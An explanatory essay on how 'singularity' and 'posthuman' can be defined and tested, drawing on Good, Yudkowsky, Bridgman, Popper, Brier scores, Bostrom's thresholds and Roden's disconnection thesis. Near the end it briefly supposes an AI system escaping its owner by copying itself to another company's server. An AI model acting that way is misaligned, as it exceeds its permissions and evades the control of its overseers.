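# Defining Posthumanity and Testing Predictions about Life after the Singularity

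## What "posthuman", "singularity" and "testable" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition to far faster, technology-driven change, after which human affairs as we know them would not continue. Writers who expect it often also expect posthumans, meaning beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, or descendants of humanity that are no longer human. Both ideas took shape in the twentieth century, largely among mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction authors, and people in the AI industry now commonly talk about them.

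In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). But on a podcast released on 6 December, he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026).

The two statements seem to conflict. Altman may have changed his mind, meant different things by the word, or spoken loosely both times. Observation can't settle the matter because, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Journalists also explained the word differently. ABC News described a threshold at which AI can improve itself, whereas Stanciuc described the point where change outruns people's ability to follow it. Either could happen without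 the other. In December Altman also described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human input, as a button that people had yet to push. If the singularity means self-improvement, his July statement looks premature by his own account, unless partial self-improvement is enough.

### Where the words come from

The oldest well-known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Stanisław Ulam's memoir of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people could not go on living in the ways familiar to them. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gave neither a date for the event nor a way to recognise it.

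The metaphor comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value grows without limit. Steady exponential growth never produces one, because a quantity that doubles every ten years is finite at every date. But if the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, the quantity can follow a formula such as x = 1/(T − t), where t is the present date. It then grows without limit as t approaches the date T, which is called a finite-time singularity. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term, for a point near which a function swings so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam did not indicate whether von Neumann meant it in the technical sense.

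The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes the key passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which did much to spread the term "singularity".

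Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, established the term "posthuman" in this literature. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that people would become posthuman through a fundamental transformation of human biology. He also treats "posthumanity" as one of four broad futures, alongside extinction, recurrent collapse and a plateau, and offers measurable criteria for it. These related terms therefore refer both to a kind of being and to a state of a whole civilization, the posthuman condition, in which basic features of human life have changed radically.

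These meanings are easy to confuse. A woman whose implants let her outthink everyone alive would be posthuman by capacity, though still human by descent. A colony on another planet might evolve over a million years into a less intelligent species, which would be posthuman by descent only. A few such beings would not create a posthuman condition if everyone else lived as people do today. A posthuman condition could also develop gradually over ten thousand years, without a singularity. Machines could transform the world abruptly while human bodies and minds stayed as they are.

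### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers on AI have long complained that "singularity" refers to several theses at once. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these theses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

The accelerating change school holds that new technology speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI or other technologies will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. The strong version is the easiest to test because extending a curve produces predicted dates.

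The event-horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. It holds that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. The strong version, the horizon claim, is that present humans cannot predict any events after the singularity. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. However, this analogy only shows that the individual steps are unpredictable, not the result. A weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still say with great confidence who will win.

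The third school takes up Good's feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If r is the average number of further improvements that each one triggers, a single initial improvement leads to a total of 2 improvements at r = 0.5 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) and 10 at r = 0.9. Above r = 1 the total has no limit, and at r = 1.1 the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. An observer could in principle estimate r, but would need a unit in which to count improvements, and "of similar magnitude" does not provide one.

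Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecast contradicts the horizon claim, which allows no such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace Moore's law. Evidence for one meaning can therefore be evidence against another, and a person who announces "the singularity" without specifying a meaning has made no definite claim. The range of usage has not narrowed much. The entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, still gives meanings from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

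### Defining a term by a measurement

Altman's statements lack an operational definition, which is one that states the measurement or procedure for deciding whether a term applies. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to establish a new way of measuring pressure before he could say what pressure he had reached.

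Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. A surveyor measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly, but measures a large tract of land by sighting along beams of light and calculating. Nobody can use a rod to measure the distance to a star. Bridgman held that "tactual" and "optical" length are strictly different concepts and deserve different names. One name is enough in practice because the two procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever both apply. He warned that the procedures might turn out to disagree when measurements become more accurate or are made in unfamiliar conditions.

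Any attempt to measure a singularity faces the same difficulty. Suppose one observer calls it a singularity when world economic output doubles within a year, and another when living conditions improve at an unprecedented rate. Output and living conditions have mostly risen together in the past, but they could diverge during the transition that these measures are supposed to detect. In his December interview, Sanders reports, Altman said that "GDP may go down" under advanced AI while people's quality of life goes up a lot. If he is right, the first observer will record a recession and the second a singularity.

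Bridgman also insisted that a concept has no meaning beyond the range in which someone can carry out the operations that define it. An IQ score, for example, compares a person with a human population, so "a machine with an IQ of 1,000" is an extrapolation that no measurement supports, and Bridgman would have asked the speaker to acknowledge that.

Few philosophers now accept all of Bridgman's doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two relevant objections. Carl Hempel argued that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with countless concepts of length and temperature and no unified account of nature. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the procedure is the whole meaning, it is valid by definition, so nobody can ask whether it is a good one. The second objection seems decisive for "posthuman". Defining a posthuman as anyone who lives past 130 would be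 perfectly clear, but a reader could reasonably object that a very old human is still human. Later psychologists came to treat an operational definition more modestly, as a provisional choice of indicators that researchers may revise. This keeps the useful part of Bridgman's idea and allows people to question whether the indicators are the right ones.

### Dates and refutation

A clear threshold does not by itself make a prediction testable. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it, although no number of white swans could prove it. "Unicorns exist" is not falsifiable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a single unicorn would prove the claim, but if we fail to find one here, one could still live elsewhere. In a passage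 of *Conjectures and Refutations*, reproduced in a Philosophy Forum thread (2019), Popper gave the example that some sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced correctly at the right time and place, summons the Devil. He believed this statement was false but pointed out that no observation could show that it was.

"A singularity will occur" is like the unicorn claim, except that the search is through time instead of space. Given an agreed threshold, people could confirm the prediction on the day the world crosses it, but they could never refute it, because the event might always lie ahead. With the same threshold, "A singularity will occur by 2045" could be judged true or false on 1 January 2046. "No singularity will ever occur" is like the swan claim, in that it could be refuted but never proved. A date is not enough without a threshold. Altman's July statement had a date, namely now, and still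 could not be checked. Ulam recalls in his memoir that after the Second World War von Neumann expected another calamity almost immediately, and records that this proved wrong. He could not judge the singularity prediction in the same way, because it had no deadline.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful and useful. Popper allowed that a theory can begin untestable and become testable later, citing Copernicus's sun-centred system. He was stricter about how people respond when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that there was an unseen planet. They also calculated where to look for it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. A forecaster who misses a date can likewise name the assumption that failed and derive a new prediction that could also fail. Merely postponing the date protects the forecast without adding anything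 to check.

### Scoring a probability

Careful forecasters seldom say that something will definitely happen. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, but this does not strictly refute him, because improbable outcomes do occur. Testing claims of this kind requires a score for how well the stated probabilities match what happened.

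The usual scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scheme that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. The yes-or-no version now in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and this outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. It ranges from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for the worst possible one.

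Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the event at 0.9 happens:

- (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better, despite one bad miss. Good's forecast scores worse than 0.25 if it is assigned any probability above 0.5. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these scores and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

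Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 0.7 and 0.30 if they state 1.

A score means little without a comparison. Brier gives ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 0.3 each time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts showed skill. There is no such record of past frequencies for singularities. A single outcome also reveals little. Someone who gives a singularity by 2045 a probability of 0.1 will score 0.81 or 0.01, and neither score will show whether 0.1 was a sensible figure. Judging the forecaster requires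 many other questions with nearer dates.

Some predictions are conditional. Bostrom wants forecasters to improve their accuracy on claims of the form "if x is done, y will result", which can be tested only when someone does x. If no one does, a sensible judge would set the prediction aside and give the forecaster no credit, even though the claim counts as true in formal logic. Good's central argument is a conditional prediction that an intelligence explosion will follow if people build an ultraintelligent machine. Its weak spot is the condition, because the machine must surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man", and that list is open-ended. As long as one person remains better than the machine at one activity, a defender can say that the test has not begun.

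The remedy is to write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for judging whether the prediction is true or false. For Good's prediction, they would have to list the activities, say how far the machine must surpass people at each, and set a deadline for the intelligence explosion. Meeting these criteria would still not show that the machine caused the explosion, because rapid progress might follow the machine but have some other source.

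## Defining posthumanity by measurable thresholds

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* defines a "posthuman condition" as a state of civilization with at least one of six characteristics, which could serve as draft resolution criteria for posthumanity. The table gives his wording for each characteristic, who could measure it, and roughly what they would find today.

| Characteristic | Who could measure it | Value today |
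|---|---|---|
| "Population greater than 1 trillion persons" | Census offices | About 8.2 billion |
| "Life expectancy greater than 500 years" | Registrars of deaths | About 73 years |
| Cognitive capacities "more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum" in a "large fraction of the population" | Psychologists, using standardised tests | Nobody, by definition |
| "Near-complete control over the sensory input", which "the majority of people" have "for most of the time" | Survey teams that record how people spend their days | No regular survey, but probably almost nobody |
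| "Human psychological suffering becoming rare occurrence" | Survey teams and doctors | More than a third of adults report a lot of worry on the previous day |
| Any other change "of magnitude or profundity comparable to that of one of the above" | Nobody in particular | Unknown |

Such a list is attractive because people can use it without agreeing on what humanity is or which technology will change it. Bostrom is interested in a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition, whatever the cause, even if nobody alters human biology. The thresholds are also so far from present values that ordinary measurement errors hardly matter. A census might miss a few per cent of the population, but a trillion people would be about 122 times the current population.

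Bostrom concedes the "vagueness and arbitrariness" of the definition, but excuses them because the rest of his paper is just as schematic. Vagueness and arbitrariness are different faults. The figure of 500 years is arbitrary, like a voting age, but people with the same records would agree on whether a society had reached it. Two honest judges could disagree about the same society when applying "large fraction", "near-complete" and "rare", because these terms are vague.

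### Five hundred years from one year's deaths

Life expectancy is the easiest characteristic to test, and the test would not take 500 years. If a person's yearly risk of dying, h, is the same at every age, their life expectancy is 1/h years, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a particular face of a six-sided die. A life expectancy of 500 years therefore corresponds to a yearly risk of 1/500, or 0.2%. Bostrom notes that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%. Many young adults are thus already below the 0.2% threshold, but their risk rises as they age.

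In a country of one million people with a 0.2% annual risk of death, about 2,000 people would die each year. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 45, the square root of 2,000. One year's records would therefore usually be enough to estimate life expectancy to within 5%.

The registrar would have to examine deaths age by age. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, an annual risk of 0.76%. Putting that into the formula gives a life expectancy of more than 130 years, but the real figure is about 73. The formula fails here because the risk of death rises steeply with age and the world has many young people.

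A deeper problem is that nobody in this society would have lived for 500 years yet. The usual statistic, period life expectancy, is the average lifespan people would have if one year's death rates at each age applied throughout their lives. If the oldest person is 110 when the risk first falls to 0.2%, there are no death rates for later ages, and the registrar has to assume that the risk stays flat. About 400 of the 500 years then come from ages that nobody has reached. Suppose some unknown form of ageing kills everyone at 200. The true average would be about 165 years, but the registrar would have declared a posthuman condition some ninety years before anyone could discover the mistake.

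A judge would also need a rule for bad years. A society with a steady 0.19% annual risk of death has a life expectancy of 526 years, but an epidemic that killed an extra 0.1% of its people would bring that year's figure down to 345. Bostrom accepts that a civilization could revert from a posthuman condition to a human one, but he presumably did not mean that one bad year would be enough. Requiring life expectancy to average more than 500 years over a ten-year period would solve this.

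### Two standard deviations above the best human

The cognitive threshold looks just as exact because it is given in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If ability follows the bell-shaped normal curve, about one person in 8.2 billion is more than 6.3 standard deviations above the average, so the ablest person alive should be near that point, with an IQ of about 195. The threshold is two standard deviations higher, near 8.3, or an IQ of about 225. On the same curve, about one person would reach it among the combined populations of two or three million planets as populous as Earth.

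No test measures IQs as high as 225. Publishers norm a test by giving it to a sample of people, usually a few thousand, to work out what each score means, and widely used tests stop at about 160, four standard deviations above the average. IQ scores are ranks converted into positions on the normal curve, and nobody holds the rank that corresponds to 225, so a person with that IQ is an extrapolation, like the machine with an IQ of 1,000. A psychologist could write harder questions and find people who answer them, but could convert the results into standard deviations only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there is no one to measure.

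Researchers could avoid this problem by counting something, such as how many digits a person can repeat after hearing them once. Most adults can repeat about seven, with a standard deviation of a little over one, so a normal curve would put the world's best at about 15. But trained memory competitors can repeat hundreds, so the maximum has to come from actual records. Adding two standard deviations would put the threshold only two or three digits above the best record. It would be remarkable if a large fraction of people could reach it, but almost entirely because the record is already so far above ordinary performance.

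The choice of task matters too, since Bostrom's phrase "cognitive capacities" does not specify whether people must pass the threshold in memory, in reasoning, in every capacity, or in any one of them. A judge must also decide whether someone who completes a task with a computer's help has the capacity being tested.

### Who counts as a person

Births on Earth are unlikely to produce a population of a trillion persons, since demographers expect the human population to peak at around ten billion this century. Settling other planets might, over a very long time. The faster route that Bostrom discusses is uploading, or brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running it as software. Copying an upload would take as long as copying any large program, perhaps minutes or hours. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one upload would become more than a trillion after 40 hours,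 provided that the computers to run them already existed.

Suppose eight billion biological humans share the world with a trillion emulations. A census office that counts only biological humans would report eight billion people, while one that also counts emulations would report 1.008 trillion. Only the second office would call the condition posthuman, though both agree about every physical fact. An office that counts emulations must still decide whether a thousand identical copies are one person or a thousand, and whether to count a paused copy.

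In his footnotes, Bostrom leaves open whether an upload would be the same person as the original and whether it would be conscious, because uploading would have enormous practical effects either way. That is reasonable for predicting wages or economic growth, but a criterion that counts persons requires answers to these questions. The answers also affect the criteria for life expectancy and sensory control, which Bostrom also expects uploading to satisfy. For example, calculating life expectancy requires deciding whether someone dies when a running copy is deleted and last week's backup is restored.

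A fixed rule, such as counting every separately running emulation that passes a stated test of behaviour, would give different census offices the same total. But anyone who believes that emulations have no inner life would regard that total as a count of programs.

### Control, suffering and the catch-all

To measure control over sensory input, survey teams could record how many hours a day people decide what they see, hear and feel. "Most of the time" for "the majority of people" means more than twelve hours a day for over four billion people, or about eight hours if sleep does not count. Someone with headphones and a screen controls part of what reaches two senses. Bostrom expects virtual reality to take up a growing share of human experience, but it would not meet the criterion if other people chose the content, as they would for a prisoner locked into a headset.

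Suffering is harder to measure because the evidence is mostly self-reports, and a culture that discouraged complaint would appear to suffer less. The criterion also needs a rate, such as the share of adults in distress on a given day. Without one, a society could meet it just by having fewer people. Even with a rate, a drug that left parents indifferent to their children's deaths would help a society qualify as posthuman.

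The final item on the list, any comparable change, removes most of the precision of the others. Crossing any one of the numerical thresholds is enough for a posthuman condition, but none of them has to be crossed. A judge could declare a posthuman condition on the day life expectancy passed 500 years. But if none of the specific thresholds had been crossed by 2100, someone who had forecast a posthuman condition by then could still point to another change and call it comparable, so the judge could not safely declare that the forecast had failed.

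Bostrom's account of history shows how loosely "comparable" can be read. He writes that there are at least a thousand times more people than in the distant past and that they live perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors. A thousandfold increase is much larger than the 122-fold increase that would bring today's population to a trillion. By that comparison, people today already live in a posthuman condition relative to Ice Age hunters, although Bostrom clearly means to count the present as human.

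Deleting the catch-all would restore the precision, but the definition would then miss some radical changes. A trillion ordinary farmers on other planets would qualify as posthuman, while ten billion people who live to 90 and share all their memories with one another, with no private thoughts, would not, even though their lives would be stranger to us. Another option is to keep the catch-all and name a panel in advance to rule on it, which at least makes clear whose judgement will decide.

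The list can also help to define a singularity, which for Bostrom is an abrupt passage into a posthuman condition. To tell it from a gradual one, an observer would need a time limit, for instance that life expectancy rises from 100 to 500 years within a decade. Bostrom does not give one. (Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a different threshold, an amount of machine intelligence.)

### A posthuman person

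A year before the list appeared in print, Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, had published a different definition, for individuals. He remarks there that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity. He then defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

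- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive
- cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and attention as well as the appreciation of things like music and humour
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people

A few posthumans would not create a posthuman condition, and such a condition could exist without any posthumans. A trillion unmodified humans in space colonies, for example, would meet Bostrom's population criterion. The definitions also treat old age differently. A society that kept frail people alive to 500 would meet the life expectancy criterion, but its members would not gain posthuman healthspan. Bostrom draws this distinction between lifespan and healthspan when he discusses Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122. Because she had clearly declined since her twenties, he does not take 122 as the human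 maximum for healthspan. His benchmark seems to be nearer 70, an age that some people reach while still quite healthy and active.

The individual definition uses the phrase "greatly exceeding" rather than a number, and Bostrom acknowledges that some of the capacities are hard to measure. Healthspan is straightforward, because people know the difference between being healthy and being sick or dead. Cognition is harder because, for instance, it is not obvious how readily someone with a good memory should forget things. Emotion is the hardest, since what counts as an improvement depends on which characters and feelings one admires. He describes posthuman emotional capacity as much more "excellent" than any current human could achieve unaided, so measuring it would first require a definition of excellence.

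### A questionnaire and a technological stage

*Are You a Transhuman?* (1989), by the futurist FM-2030 (formerly F. M. Esfandiary), was an earlier attempt to put a number on the transition. It contains 25 self-tests, which he calls monitors. The total score gives a "rate of personal growth": 700 points or more is rapid, 550 to 699 moderate, 400 to 549 slow, and anything lower near zero. Much of the total reflects FM-2030's opinions. For example, readers earn two points in the vocabulary test for preferring "single" to "bachelor". He describes the tests as "not conclusive but suggestive".

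The last monitor, "How Transhuman Are You?", mostly covers the reader's body and personal history. It has twelve yes-or-no items worth one point each, and a score above seven marks the reader as an "advanced forerunner" of posthumans. Some items concern technology and the body, such as having implants, a device in the brain, major body reconstruction, continuous remote monitoring of bodily processes and a portable communication device. Others are being androgynous, having been conceived by in vitro fertilisation, having donated sex cells or acted as a surrogate mother, being free of ties to family and nation, having been in space, and having died and been revived.

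The test is easy to score and reproducible, but it measures the wrong thing. Consider a man conceived by in vitro fertilisation who once donated sperm. He has a heart implant, electrodes in his brain for Parkinson's disease, a monitored insulin pump, a reconstructed face and a mobile phone, and doctors have revived him after a cardiac arrest. He scores eight and counts as a forerunner of posthumans, though he may be unable to climb the stairs. In *Re: Transhumanist Declaration*, Aegis (1998) copied out the questions for an online discussion and observed that transhumanists had already moved away from FM-2030's definition. Leitl (1998) replied that people then had to be "pretty sick" to have such implants, so their lives were probably shorter than average. The questionnaire is also out of date, because most adults on Earth now earn the point for portable communication.

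Bostrom used another threshold in his 2003 simulation argument, which concerns whether people might be living in a computer simulation. He defined the "posthuman stage" as the point at which humankind has acquired most of the technological capabilities that are demonstrably consistent with physical laws and with limits on materials and energy. This threshold measures what a civilization could do rather than how its members live. As Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity*, obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it, so a civilization could reach the posthuman stage and still choose to have a population of eight billion and a lifespan of 80 years.

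To apply this threshold, someone would have to list the possible capabilities and check whether humankind had more than half of them. The list would not be pure guesswork, because engineers can use known physics and simulation to study some machines before anyone can build them. But the result depends on how one divides the capabilities into items. "Space travel" could be one item or a separate item for each planet, and a civilization might have most of one list and little of the other.

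### Does crossing the line matter?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to the goal that these thresholds represent, though not to benchmarks themselves. Blackford (2021) reports in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. His benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and Calment's lifespan. Radical enhancement is close to Bostrom's definition of an individual posthuman, but Agar draws the opposite practical conclusion. Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that the value of experiences is relative to a species, which gives humans a strong reason to remain human.

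The argument depends on two ways of valuing a capacity, described in *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). On the "objective ideal", more of a good capacity is never worse for the person who has it, though each extra unit may add less. On the "anthropocentric ideal", value can peak and then fall, so an extra 100 IQ points might benefit someone while an extra 500 might harm them. Value can fall because some goods exist only within an activity. A chess champion could get money from sources other than prizes, but can enjoy the planning and careful thought involved in chess only by playing it.

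The review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his discussion of Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second. A player with an equally powerful brain chip could compete with the machine on equal terms. In Agar's view, the player would lose the experience of developing a talent over many years, and if everyone had the chip, chess would lose its point. He also doubts that human memory could sustain a person's identity for two hundred years or more. If so, someone might cross Bostrom's threshold for lifespan well after losing the identity that made a long life worth wanting.

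The reviewer finds much of this speculative. The technology that extends life might also strengthen memory, and brilliant descendants who found our problems boring could presumably find harder ones. He adds that computers have already expanded human intellectual abilities far beyond what anyone in the eighteenth century could have expected, and asks whether a critic at that time would have been right to condemn them. The comparison is only partly fair, because Agar is worried about changes to people themselves, whereas a computer is a separate device that can be switched off. Still, nobody has evidence about how a 300-year-old remembers being young. If Agar is right about memory, another useful measurement would be how much of their earlier lives very old people can recall and still care about.

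Agar's argument is stronger as advice than as an objection to a definition, because classifying something does not require recommending it. Bostrom warns beside one of his graphs of technological development that "up" is not necessarily "better". The objection has more force against the choice of what to measure. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that if any capacity beyond the normal human range counts as an enhancement, a drug that allowed people to gain enormous amounts of weight would qualify. Agar and Bostrom avoid this by restricting the list to capacities such as intelligence and stamina, but deciding what belongs on the list draws on views about which capacities are worth having.

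Thresholds also depend on whose abilities provide the baseline. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes that each generation could enhance itself moderately once the previous generation's enhancements had become normal. Every step would satisfy Agar, but the result would eventually be radical by present standards. If average cognitive ability rose by half a standard deviation per generation, the average person would pass the 8.3 mark after 17 generations, or roughly four or five centuries, without anyone experiencing an abrupt change. Those people would be posthuman if "current human maximum" meant the maximum in 2009, but would never be posthuman if it meant the maximum in the year of testing, because that benchmark would rise with them. A usable definition therefore needs to specify the date to which "current" refers.

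Defenders of thresholds can reply that a rough measure is better than none, which is true if the measure at least puts cases in the right order. A society with a life expectancy of 300 years is further from present conditions than one with a life expectancy of 90, and moving the threshold from 500 to 400 does not change that. FM-2030's questionnaire gets the order wrong, because it ranks a man with a failing heart above a healthy athlete. The population criterion gets it right only among people who agree on who is a person. Death rates work best, because two people who disagree about whether anyone should want to live for 500 years could still bet on whether the yearly risk of death will fall below 0.2% at every measurable age by 2100, and agree on who won.

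## Defining posthumans by a break with human society

Bostrom's thresholds describe how people live and what they can do, whereas the philosopher David Roden looks at what a being depends on. In his account, posthumans are descendants of humanity that technology has enabled to live outside human society, much as feral animals live outside the farm. They need not be clever, long-lived or happy, so an observer checking whether they existed would study how they got their supplies rather than test their intelligence.

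### The disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) distinguishes two senses of "human". Narrow humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The wide human is the whole system of interdependent people, institutions and artefacts. Something belongs to it for as long as it both depends on the system for its own continued functioning and helps the system operate. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals therefore belong to the wide human, as people do.

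Roden groups people with their tools because each depends on the other. A city or a financial market stops working without people, and people cannot do long division without a number system they learned from others. Technology has even shaped human bodies. Dairy farming, for instance, favoured adults who could digest milk.

Posthumans might come from any part of this system, so Roden counts AI systems, synthetic organisms and uploaded minds as possible descendants, along with biological offspring. He defines a "wide human descendant" as an entity that results from a technically mediated process whose cause was either part of the wide human or another wide human descendant. The second option extends the definition through any number of generations. If people design a machine, which designs a second machine, which designs a third, all three are wide human descendants.

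The disconnection thesis holds that a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if it has "ceased to belong to" the wide human "as a result of technical alteration", or is a wide descendant of such a being. Under the second condition, a robot built by machines that had broken away from human society would still be posthuman if it took a job in a human office and came to depend on that society. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes a posthuman as something that "now acts outside" the wide human, which seems to exclude this robot.

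Only agents can disconnect, because otherwise a discarded phone would count as posthuman once it had no human use. Roden's minimal agent is a system that maintains itself. Its "functional autonomy" is its capacity to exploit the world to survive, and to become useful to other things in turn. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. An agent in this sense need not be a moral agent, as noted in a review of Roden's 2014 book, *Posthuman Life* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A posthuman might deliberate better than any person and still lack the feelings and motives that lead people to act morally.

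### Neither an essence nor a list of powers

Another approach would define posthumans as beings that lack some property essential to humans, such as rationality. People would then know in advance what each kind of posthuman had lost and could judge whether the loss mattered. Roden objects that if there is such an essence, nobody knows what it is. He also argues that essences play no part in the best explanations of how species arise. Natural selection works on differences between individuals, and many philosophers of biology regard a species as a particular population with a history, not as a type with a required property. The disconnection thesis is compatible with a human essence but does not rely on one.

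Roden objects to Bostrom's list of posthuman capacities because some routes out of humanity would involve losses as well as gains. Suppose people linked their brains and learned to think together richly without language. They would gain a capacity that nobody has now, but might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white. His other example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose drones have lost their personal capacity for reflection.

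Bostrom could reply that one greatly increased capacity is enough to meet his definition, whatever else the being has lost. The Borg would then qualify, if the collective counts as a single being. The reply works less well for the linked thinkers, because their new way of thinking may not be an increase in any capacity that humans have.

### Cutting off the supplies

Roden does not offer a test. In 2018 he conceded that the thesis "has no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". Still, one can build a rough test from his definition by listing what an agent needs in order to persist and finding out who provides it:

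- energy or food
- materials, spare parts and repairs
- protection from weather, disease and attack
- a way to make more of its kind
- the knowledge to do all this, and a way to pass it on

The test is what would happen if people and their institutions stopped providing any of these. A useful measure is the time until the agent runs out of something it needs and cannot replace. Counting the needs it meets for itself would be misleading. Suppose a colony of robots makes 99% of its parts by weight but buys processors that last ten years. Without new supplies, the colony will stop in about ten years. An agent passes if it can replace everything it needs, so that it and its successors could carry on indefinitely.

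A domestic pig that escapes into a forest may well pass this part of the test, since it can feed itself and breed. But it isn't posthuman, because no technical alteration enabled it to leave, and its wild ancestors could already live in forests. Suppose engineers give farmed salmon a gene for tolerating extreme cold, and some escape and breed in waters where no salmon could live before. These fish maintain themselves, descend from part of the wide human, and persist outside it because of a technical alteration. Under the thesis as worded, they are posthuman, which seems wrong. Roden elsewhere describes posthumans as "powerful nonhuman agents". The word "powerful" might exclude salmon, but it would also bring back the kind of threshold he wanted to avoid.

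A heavily enhanced person can be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's test. Bostrom would call a healthy woman of 250 posthuman if she could outthink everyone alive today. But if she buys her food, and her implants need a surgeon and factory-made parts every few years, she depends on human society more than almost anyone in history and so fails Roden's test. The same applies to a whole society that changes together. In Brennan's scenario of moderate enhancement in every generation, the average person eventually passes Bostrom's cognitive threshold, but nobody disconnects from the wide human because it changes along with its members.

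Roden wrote in 2013 that AI systems had not disconnected, because people had to build and maintain them and other human artefacts had to power them. AI has become far more capable since then, but this is still true. A present-day system can write software for hours without supervision, but it runs on chips from human-run factories, in data centres that people power, cool and repair. A system that escaped its owner by copying itself to another company's server would still depend on human society. A much less intelligent machine could disconnect if it mined its own materials and built working copies of itself.

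Some cases have no clear answer. A computer worm spreads without anyone's permission and contributes nothing, so it does not meet Roden's two-part condition for belonging to the wide human. But it cannot function without computers that people keep running, so it has not gone feral either. Members of a self-sufficient Mars colony might have engineered resistance to radiation but still speak English and live under familiar laws. They may have left the wide human, or their colony may still be part of it. It is also unclear whether an agent must live apart from the wide human or only be able to. An economy run by machines might be able to make everything it needs but still buy human goods because they are cheaper.

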